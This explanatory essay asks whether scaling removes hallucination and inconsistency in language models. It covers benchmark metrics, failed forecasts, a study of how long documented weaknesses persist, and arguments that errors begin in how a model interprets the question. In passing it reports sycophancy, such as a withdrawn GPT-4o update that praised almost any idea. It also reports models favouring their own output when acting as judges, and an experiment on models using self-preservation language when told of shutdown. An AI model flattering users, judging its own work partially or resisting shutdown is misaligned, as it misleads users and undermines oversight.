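# Does scaling remove hallucination and inconsistency in language models, or do these failures begin before reasoning?

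## What do hallucination, inconsistency and scaling mean?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent, confident statements that are false or unsupported. They are also sometimes inconsistent, giving different answers to the same question. Many people expect both faults to fade as developers scale models up, making them larger and better at reasoning. Others think the faults arise earlier, while the model is forming an internal representation of what the question means, so better reasoning comes too late to help. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how a model gets from a question to an answer and what published error rates measure.

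### From a question to an answer

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" The correct answer is Jon Fosse.

Software first splits the question into about a dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list using the model's parameters (also called weights), which are numbers fixed by training. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. An operation called attention lets the list for one token take in information from others, so the numbers at "Prize" come to reflect the "Nobel" before it, and the numbers at the end of the question come to reflect the whole question. The pattern of numbers that stands for a word, name or question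 at a given layer is its representation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes representations as growing more abstract from one layer to the next.

After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to choose among them, greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) writes the rule as

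a_t = argmax P(v | x, a_<t), over all tokens v in the vocabulary,

where x is the question and a_<t is whatever the model has written so far. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. The answer therefore comes out in pieces, "Jon" and then "Fosse". If the first piece of "Haruki" has the higher probability, the answer is likely to be Haruki Murakami, the false one in Liu and colleagues' example. Press speculation has linked Murakami to the prize for years, so it would be no surprise if the statistics of ordinary text favoured him. Nothing in the procedure consults a list of winners, unless a developer has attached a search tool. Chat products also usually draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is one reason why the same question can get two answers.

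The parameters get their values in two stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a huge amount of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Facts about Nobel laureates enter the parameters as a by-product, because they help to predict text about the laureates. During post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and they reward some outputs and penalise others. Those rewards shape how the model answers, including whether it responds "Murakami" or "I don't know".

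Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. A model with a trace checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The same parameters produce the trace one token at a time, just as they produce any other text. The trace helps because it gives the model more text to work from when it produces the answer.

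### False, unfaithful, inconsistent, or no answer

The claim about Murakami's prize is the simplest kind of hallucination, a false statement about the world. The word also has older senses. Liu and colleagues trace it to 2019 research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary stating that the company exceeded expectations contradicts the article, and a reader can see this from the article alone.

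A model's answer can be true and still contradict the document it was given. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text says Google was founded in 2001, and the model correctly answers 1998. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a model can also follow a misleading source faithfully and be wrong about the world. The survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, defines hallucination broadly to include both inaccurate text and text without outside support. Its definition therefore covers a reply that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, when the reference text gives no such date, even though the date may well be right.

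So a hallucination figure means little unless researchers specify the standard of truth. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might count that as a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not. Liu and colleagues propose naming the reference in advance (a document, a database or the real world), with a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. This definition is narrower than Alansari and Luqman's because it classes a claim as unknown, not hallucinated, if nobody can establish whether it is true.

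Measuring inconsistency requires no reference, because it compares a model's answers only with each other. These can be answers to repetitions of one question, to different wordings of it, or to the same question in different contexts. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* measures inconsistency across wordings. It takes the model's greedy answer to each of several paraphrases of a question and records the share that agree with the most common answer. If seven of ten paraphrases yield "Fosse" and three yield "Murakami", the score is 0.7. Greedy decoding removes random sampling, so any disagreement comes from the wording, apart from slight numerical variation in the hardware. Across 13 models, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed whether the answer was correct on up to 23% of questions.

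If a question has a single correct answer and a model gives two that conflict, at least one of them is false. But consistent answers can also be false, so a measure of consistency will miss some hallucinations. If ten paraphrases of a question all yield the same wrong answer, "Murakami", the model still scores a perfect 1.0 for consistency. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and requires that the greedy answer be wrong and that fifteen more answers drawn at random all mean the same thing.

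A model can also abstain, meaning it gives no answer. Abstention is neither a hallucination nor a success, and which models look reliable depends heavily on whether a test counts it as harmless or as a failure.

### Three meanings of scaling

In the strict sense, scaling means giving a model more parameters or training it on more data. People also use the word for letting a model compute for longer when it answers, usually by writing a longer reasoning trace, while its parameters stay the same. The distinction matters to the dispute because a model that reasons for longer over the same parameters begins from the same representation of the question.

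According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress over the past decade came largely from larger training runs, but since January 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A new model that makes fewer errors than its predecessor may differ from it in all three, so comparing the two is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Outsiders often cannot separate the causes, because companies disclose little about how they build their leading models. Research on size relies heavily on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count.

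### Counting errors

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one of the main tests of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience*. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The original version had 6,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that no longer separated the models and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

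The models work without search tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which the models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then gives each reply one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is unsure of the value counts as not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance and then mentions two possible names also counts as not attempted. The grading is strict about version numbers, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is "1.5.0". Some of the errors the benchmark counts as hallucinations are therefore closer to carelessness than to invention.

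Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Subtracting the index from accuracy (in percentage points) gives the share of wrong answers, which is not one of the benchmark's headline figures.

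The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so a model can have a lower rate than another while giving more wrong answers. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures means it answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, though the published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. A much weaker model that got 20% right, got 40% wrong and abstained on the remaining 40% would have a hallucination rate of 40 divided by 80, or 50%. That is lower than Fable 5.2's rate, even though the weaker model would give more than three times as many wrong answers.

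| | Right | Wrong-answer share | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% | 67 |
| Invented model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | −20 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Both rates are legitimate, but they measure different things. The wrong-answer share matters to someone who relies on a model's answers, because it measures how often they will be wrong. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A model that gives 2,999 right answers and one wrong guess has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it knows nearly everything. A model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of 0% but is useless. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model's net score of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

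The two rates are easy to confuse. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%. The figures are consistent under the benchmark's own definition, which divides incorrect answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The model missed 46% of the questions, and 88% of 46% is about 40%. Subtracting that from its 54% accuracy gives a net score close to the 13 that the article reports.

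A change in the hallucination rate can mislead in the same way. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5 on the older set of questions and found that the rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. Accuracy had also risen, from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the formulas give a wrong-answer share of about 22.0% for the older model and 23.8% for the newer one. The newer model attempted more questions, and its shares of right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points. Its net score therefore did not change, although the higher hallucination rate alone would suggest a marked decline in reliability.

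## Why do many people expect a more intelligent model to be more reliable?

People who expect hallucination and inconsistency to fade usually think that more intelligent models will be more reliable. According to this view, the capability account, scaling and better reasoning will remove both faults, much as a student who learns more and thinks harder makes fewer mistakes. Its supporters have at least four arguments, each based on a different assumption, so one can fail without weakening the others.

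### The arguments and what they assume

The oldest argument starts from how well models predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from about a thousand parameters to more than a billion. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As long as the models had enough data and training time, the loss followed a smooth curve:

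L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplied the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. Text about the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature will usually name Jon Fosse, so a model that predicts text better should also be more likely to give the true answer.

This assumes that when a model's average loss improves, its predictions of the facts people ask about improve too. Suppose a model raises its probability for "Jon" from 0.5 to 0.9. Its loss on that token drops from 0.69 to 0.11, but if only one token in a thousand is like this, the average falls by less than 0.001. The argument also assumes that probable text is true. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives legal briefs as a counterexample.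 Real briefs cite precedents, and lawyers never write in them that they don't know the case law. If a model doesn't know the precedents, an invented citation looks more like a real brief than an admission of ignorance would, so training the model to predict text favours the invention.

A second argument is that larger models can store more facts. A small model has to use its parameters for patterns that help with most text, such as grammar and famous names, while a larger one also has room for obscure laureates. If hallucinations are guesses that fill gaps in knowledge, a model with fewer gaps should hallucinate less. This holds only if the fact is in the training data, which excludes later events, and if the model can retrieve it however the user words the question. It also requires that the model not become more likely to guess when it lacks a fact, but Claude Fable 5.1 did on AA-Omniscience.

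Another reason is that a more intelligent model might be better at catching its own mistakes. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, a model might draft "Murakami" in its reasoning trace, then recall that Fosse gave that year's Nobel lecture and correct itself before it answers. If 20% of drafts are wrong and the check catches nine in ten of those errors, only 2% of the final answers are wrong. But the same parameters produce the draft and the check, so whatever caused an error may also make the check miss it, and the check could be least reliable for the errors the model is most confident about. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work when grading, and were sometimes more so. This bias is different from missing a factual error, but the result is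 evidence against assuming that a smarter model judges itself more impartially.

The last argument is that larger models are better at estimating whether they know something. Its classic source is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that larger models were better at proposing an answer and then estimating the probability that it was true. On multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the large models were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they gave an 80% probability were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions worked well on familiar kinds of question but were less well calibrated on new ones.

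A calibrated model could in principle use its confidence to decide when to abstain. The Omniscience Index adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for abstaining. Answering with confidence p therefore scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half. It will still be wrong on a fifth of the questions it answers with 80% confidence, so calibration lets a developer choose how many errors to accept but doesn't remove them. Users may also dislike a model that abstains more often. OpenAI's chief executive says in ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* that developers could stop models from saying anything they aren't sure of, but that the result "won't have the magic that people like so much."

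All four arguments are about how often a model is right, which does not by itself establish that it is consistent. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* explains the difference with a model that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it succeeds four times in a row about 41% of the time (0.8^4). A model that always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average but is perfectly consistent. Real models fall in between. According to the essay, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 37% of attempts in a test of customer support for a bank, and completed about 21% of tasks on all four tries. If every attempt had independently had a 37% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of tasks on all four. More than half of its successes therefore came on tasks it completed on every try, and the rest came on tasks it sometimes failed. A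 higher average would not by itself show which of these two groups of successes had grown.

### The forecasts

At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, a computer scientist asked Altman about hallucination. Altman replied that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half to two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*). He also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth did.

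Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, made a bolder forecast the same month, writing that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025." Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reports that Yudkowsky replied "Bet?" and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an opponent of these forecasts, said he had offered to stake $25,000. It also reports Marcus's claim that Suleyman then defined "largely eliminated" to allow a model to be wrong 20% of the time. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Generative AI's Most Prominent Skeptic Doubles Down*, Marcus recalls that the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be gone within three months but declined a $100,000 bet.

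Some of the optimism came more from developers' financial incentives than from models' growing intelligence. Crovitz, who runs the news-rating company NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because their developers wanted to sell to companies and governments that insist on accuracy. (NewsGuard itself licensed its ratings to Microsoft for this purpose.) The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book also says that a fix would be lucrative and that many people are working on one, but it adds that the problem may be unusually stubborn, since it has survived all this effort. The financial incentive is little evidence that scaling will provide the fix.

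In April 2024 Raza Habib, co-founder of the software company Humanloop, argued that hallucination could be solved because models are "surprisingly well calibrated" after pre-training. Training on human preferences then undoes this, he said, so developers only had to preserve the calibration. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, reports that when pressed for a date, Habib answered, "Within a year." In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that models probably hallucinate less than people do, depending on how one measures it, though in more surprising ways. This only compares models with people, so a model could meet the standard and still hallucinate often.

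The forecasts that hallucination would end by a certain date were wrong. It outlasted Hoffman's three months and was still in the news a year after the latest date in Altman's range. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described invented material in a consultancy's report about AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 alone, based on an audit of papers in four large research archives. A separate check of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026).

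These counts can rise even while the error rate per answer falls, because they also depend on how many authors use AI and how many fake references editors miss. So they don't show that models got worse, and Altman's milder prediction, that the problem would be in a much better place, may well have come true.

Suleyman's forecast is harder to settle because he named no test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released in November 2025, answered 40% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrong, twice the limit that Marcus says Suleyman set. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the revised questions wrong, well within that limit. Many older models would have met the limit on an easier test.

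The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable." She also predicted that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be more obscure and harder for readers to notice. Topaz's experience fits this prediction. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked every citation because he knew about hallucination, yet a journal editor still questioned a reference that turned out to be fake.

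### How long documented weaknesses last

The broadest evidence for the capability account comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, by Queen and Zou (2026) at Stanford University. They tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held by repeating each experiment on 20 models, large and small, released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they then fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with model release date.

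The result is a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. A finding counts as expired if the trend line fell to 0.2 or less by September 30, 2026.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche fields, failing questions that combine two facts |
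| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output as a judge, praise that follows the user's preference, unevenly distributed "random" numbers |

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in his commentary *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads the results as showing that the best models are at or near zero. However, a finding can be labeled "expired" without the rate falling that far. On a simple reading of the rule, a drop to a fifth of the original rate, or 11%, would be enough, so about one reference in ten could still be fake.

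Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that an effect lasts about 16 months on average after publication. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the paper that described it, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women lasted more than three years. Queen and Zou estimated these lifetimes only for findings that had expired. Because they left out the 28 that hadn't, the average is too short to apply to weaknesses in general.

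Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, grew in one form, praise that follows the user's stated preference. But six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception expired, despite that news report's headline that models flatter more and more. One of the six was that models drop a correct answer when a user objects, a form of inconsistency across contexts. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) supports this, finding that newer generations differ from older ones in whether they hold a position under pressure.

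Overall, the pattern supports the capability account for failures that look like a lack of skill. The support is weaker for hallucination in niche fields, which has decreased but not disappeared, and Bender expected errors to end up in roughly those fields. Developers are also most likely to hear about and train against widely cited weaknesses, so the weaknesses described in the 50 findings may have faded faster than those nobody has publicised.

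*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) also gives reason for caution about older evidence. It found that across 1,845 publications, the language models evaluated had a median age of 15.6 months on the day of publication, so many results were about superseded models when they appeared.

### Why newer does not simply mean larger

Queen and Zou plot their trend lines against release date, not parameter count. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data, post-training and how long they reason, and any of these could have made invented citations rare.

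Post-training alone can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had begun to praise almost any idea. According to Губайловский, the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes in further training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares GPT-4o with its successor in ChatGPT and attributes the successor's lower sycophancy to company policy. The same researchers also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and saw its behaviour reverse completely, so a model can change even when its name stays the same.

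Figures for computing power don't separate the causes either. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites an estimate that "effective compute" has grown about tenfold a year since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, or roughly 10,000-fold over four years. "Effective" means that the estimate counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, so a model with no more parameters than its predecessor can look like a large step up in scale. To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to compare models that share their training data and post-training and differ only in their number of parameters.

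## What is the argument that these failures begin before reasoning?

A person who misunderstands a question can think carefully and still give the wrong answer. According to the upstream account, the same is true of language models. Suppose someone asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, but the model represents the question as something closer to one about the 2022 prize. The model may then recall the 2022 laureate, Annie Ernaux, confirm in its reasoning trace that she won a Nobel for literature, and name her with confidence. Each step after the misreading is sound, so reasoning for longer in the same way would produce the same answer.

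### The argument, premise by premise

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, state most of the argument for planning tasks such as scheduling medication. A plan can follow logically from a model's picture of the task, they point out, and still fail because the picture left out a constraint. In their view, prompting a model to reason step by step improves "how models reason, but not what they reason over." Extended from planning to questions in general, and from prompting to scaling, the argument runs as follows:

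1. Reasoning works on an interpretation of the question.
2. That interpretation can be wrong, or can change when only the wording or context changes.
3. Valid steps carry a fault in the interpretation through to the answer.
4. Scaling and longer reasoning improve the steps and leave the interpretation as it was.

Therefore, scaling and longer reasoning cannot remove hallucination or inconsistency.

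The argument is appealing partly because it explains both hallucination and inconsistency with one cause. A wrong interpretation leads to a false answer, and an unstable one leads to different answers to the same question.

The third premise is too strong, because valid reasoning from a false premise can still reach a true conclusion. If the user asks whether the 2023 laureate was European, a model that misidentifies the laureate as Ernaux will still correctly answer yes. Reasoning also includes more than deduction, since a model can return to the question partway through, use the correct year and start again. A safer premise is that valid steps do not by themselves remove the fault.

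A little arithmetic shows how much then depends on the fourth premise. Let r be the chance that the model interprets a question correctly at first, q the chance that its trace catches a misreading, and s the chance that the remaining steps are right. Leaving out lucky guesses,

accuracy = [r + (1 − r) × q] × s

If r is 0.9 and the trace never catches a misreading, raising s from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts accuracy from 72% to about 89%. Better steps alone cannot raise it past 90%. If the trace catches half of the misreadings, the limit rises to 95%. If scaling also raises r, there is no fixed limit. Someone who holds the capability account can therefore accept the first two premises and the weaker version of the third but expect r and q to grow with s, so the dispute is over the fourth premise.

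Kumar and Rana's own remedy fits poorly with that premise. They tell the model to list the people and objects involved, the possible actions and the constraints before it attempts a solution. The same model writes this list with the same parameters, so if the method works, extra text at answer time can improve the interpretation too. Their evidence that it works is weak, because they rated selected plans themselves on scales such as low, medium and high.

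### Versions of the account

Other writers put the fault in different places, and not all of them need the fourth premise.

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) argues that reasoning requires separate units for propositions, and that language models represent only tokens and the relations between them. A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, which can be true or false. "Jon Fosse won the 2023 prize" and "The 2023 prize went to Jon Fosse" express the same one. A unit for a proposition would have a truth value, and training would tie it to a checkable fact. A developer could also find and change it without affecting the units around it. Without such units, he argues, truth cannot constrain what a model writes, and logic can't compensate. A reasoner can use "If it rains, the path will be wet" to reach a true conclusion only if it can represent "it is raining" as true. He calls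 the reasoning that models display an "explanatory fiction."

Mácha calls this the truth representation problem. He distinguishes it from the truth source problem, which is that training text contains falsehoods with nothing to reliably mark them as false. For instance, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print more often than its correction. Cleaner data would help with the source problem, but he thinks a model trained only on truths could still combine them into something false.

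Mácha's most concrete evidence comes from attempts to edit single facts. In 2021 De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave Namibia's capital as "Namibia". After the edit the model answered "Windhoek", but it had also become less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. The two facts evidently shared parameters. This makes it harder to repair models one fact at a time, but it does not show that an unedited model misinterprets questions. Mácha describes his argument as conceptual. His proposed remedy is to give each basic proposition its own direction in the model's number space, which he describes as speculative. He also says that representing propositions is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucination.

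The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about what models represent. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a model's middle layers can carry propositions, and that predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs about the world. To the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs, he replies that people give many wrong answers too. Mácha has two main answers. The first is that the middle layers take shape in post-training and are therefore unstable. This is mistaken, because pre-training sets the parameters of every layer. The second draws on Donald Davidson, who held that we can credit a speaker with beliefs only if we can interpret most of what the speaker says as true. Mácha thinks models say too many false things to qualify. But Claude Fable 5.2 answered only about 12% of AA-Omniscience's difficult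 questions wrongly, so it is hard to see why it would fail Davidson's test.

Mácha has a stronger case when he says that one statistical mechanism produces both a model's true statements and its false ones. This means nothing guarantees that an answer is true, but the share of false answers need not stay high. The capability account could be nearly right about that share even if Mácha is right about propositions.

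Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, trace these failures to the relation between the model and the world. They begin with the symbol grounding problem, which asks how symbols come to be about things. People connect the word "snow" to snow by seeing it, touching it and having to justify what they say about it. A model has no contact with snow and learns only how people write about it. They argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by relying on meaning that people have already given to words through such experience and justification.

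They also give a precise test for hallucination. Let P_human be the set of claims that a well-placed person could draw from reliable sources on a question, and P_AI the set of claims that a reader would draw from the model's reply. The reply is sound if

P_AI ⊆ P_human

so that every claim in the reply also belongs to the human set. Asked for the main inputs to photosynthesis, a model that replies "light and carbon dioxide" passes, although it leaves out water. One that replies "light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. A refusal passes automatically, because it makes no claims and the empty set is a subset of every set.

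It is less clear that borrowed meaning causes false answers. Most people know about Fosse's prize only from reading or hearing about it. Floridi and colleagues accept that people can ground what they say in such testimony, because it leads back to someone with direct contact. Training text leads back to such people too. They also list several other ways a reply can go wrong: splitting text into tokens can lose information, datasets can be biased, random sampling can pick a wrong token when the model has learned the right one, and the reader can misunderstand the reply. They expect better data, tools and checking to widen the range of questions that get sound answers. Their paper thus supports the claim that hallucination is built into current models, but gives little support to the fourth premise.

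The formal analysis does identify one fault that begins before reasoning, which is ambiguity in the prompt. Suppose two people both ask "Who won the Nobel Prize in 2023?", but one means the literature prize and the other means the peace prize. An answer is safe for both only if it is correct on either reading. A larger model still can't determine from the question which prize the user means, although it could ask.

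*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) attributes hallucination to the transformer, the attention-based design behind most leading language models. The paper draws on Martin Heidegger's idea that people understand things within a world of time, mood and practical concern, which rules out some thoughts from the start. In a transformer, tokens relate only to other tokens, and the paper calls the resulting space of meanings "flat." Its best example is a prompt which states that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may describe the influence in detail, even though Galileo was born nearly nineteen centuries after Aristotle died. Yet the same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked for them directly. This fits the argument that the failure begins before reasoning,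 because the model has the relevant facts and the framing of the question determines whether it uses them.

The rest of Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence is weaker. They present seven outputs from GPT-4, an old model, each chosen to illustrate a type of error. They also tested twelve models with ten trials per condition, but that experiment measured how often the models used the language of self-preservation when told of a shutdown, so it provides little evidence about factual errors. They state that "scaling does not cure hallucination" without comparing models of different sizes.

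They also claim that a transformer cannot abstain, since it must always produce another token. But that token can begin the sentence "I don't know", and models do abstain when tested on AA-Omniscience. They concede that newer models are less likely to be fooled about Aristotle and Galileo, but attribute this to "scaffolding", which they say includes reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so it is odd to treat it as something built around the model. If every improvement counts as scaffolding, no improvement could be evidence against the theory.

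*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models lack a marker of where a statement came from. A model writes recalled facts, inferences and guesses in the same fluent style. The paper argues that more capacity or training data will not solve the underlying problem as long as neither models nor people keep track of the difference. It acknowledges that the evidence for this is weaker for models than for people. It also allows that a model's internal activity may differ between recall and improvisation, and that the model lacks a component to use that difference. IvY's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further, claiming that no internal mechanism available while the model runs could distinguish recall from improvisation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that large models can estimate,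 often quite well, whether an answer they have proposed is true.

A marker of this kind could also change a confident "Murakami" to "I'm not sure". That would prevent a hallucination but, unlike a better interpretation, would not bring the model any closer to "Fosse".

Several informal essays make the strongest versions of the claim that these failures begin before reasoning, but they offer little evidence. *Meaning Architecture* claims that a single variable predicts when a system's meaning will start to "drift", but it gives neither data nor a method for measuring the variable. *The Semantic Hazard* (2025) argues that systems which combine many correct signals need an explicit "Meaning Layer" before they analyse anything. Hyperight's *Why Semantic Consistency Matters More Than Model Accuracy* cites no study either, but it gives a useful example in which a company asks an AI agent to calculate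 what a typical customer is worth. The company's sales database counts anyone with a login as a customer, while its finance department counts only people who have signed a contract and paid. The agent may do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a result that is wrong for both departments. But the fault here is in the company's records. It would mislead a human analyst too, and a more capable model might notice the conflict.

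The paper *Hallucinations Live in Variance* comes close to making the account true by definition, because it uses "hallucination" only for cases in which prompts with the same meaning activate inconsistent pathways inside the model. It attributes consistent falsehoods to bias or missing knowledge. By that definition, a model that answers "Murakami" to every paraphrase of the question is wrong but isn't hallucinating. The definition is useful for studying instability, but it cannot show that unstable meaning causes hallucinations in the usual sense, which includes consistent falsehoods.

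### Where interpretation ends and reasoning begins

Engineers use "inference" for any running of a trained model, including the calculations that produce its representation of a question. Before inference in this sense, only the model's parameters exist, so nothing yet represents the question's meaning. A transformer also has no separate reasoning stage that starts once it has interpreted the question. The layers that connect "Prize" to "Nobel" may already be making "Fosse" more likely. To test the upstream account, researchers therefore have to choose a dividing line, such as between early and late layers, or between the model's reading of a question and the steps it writes afterwards.

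The layers matter most for questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the 2023 literature laureate was born?" The model has to identify Fosse from the description early enough for later layers to get from Norway to Oslo. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Mor Geva's research group found that larger models tend to spend the first half of their layers extracting a single fact, however many layers they have. This partly supports the fourth premise, since added depth does not let the model extract the first fact in fewer layers. But the chance of success still rises with the number of layers, and a reasoning trace improves it further by splitting the question into two simpler ones.

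Some errors appear to arise much later. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examined Qwen and Llama models with between 0.8 billion and 72 billion parameters at the moment they committed to an answer. In the versions trained to follow instructions, 16% to 47% of hallucinations occurred even though the model already gave substantial probability to the correct answer. Such errors are hard to attribute to a misread question. Their share of hallucinations rose steadily with model size, though larger models did not necessarily make more of them in total. If scaling removes errors caused by missing knowledge, late errors will make up a growing share of the remainder.

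The other distinction is between kinds of error in the written trace. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, distinguishes steps that draw a wrong conclusion from a correct premise from steps that start with a wrong premise. It also classifies premises by whether they came from the puzzle's clues or from the model's earlier steps. Only errors about the clues support the upstream account. A wrong premise that came from an earlier bad deduction is a reasoning error, and counting it as a misreading would make the account look stronger than it is.

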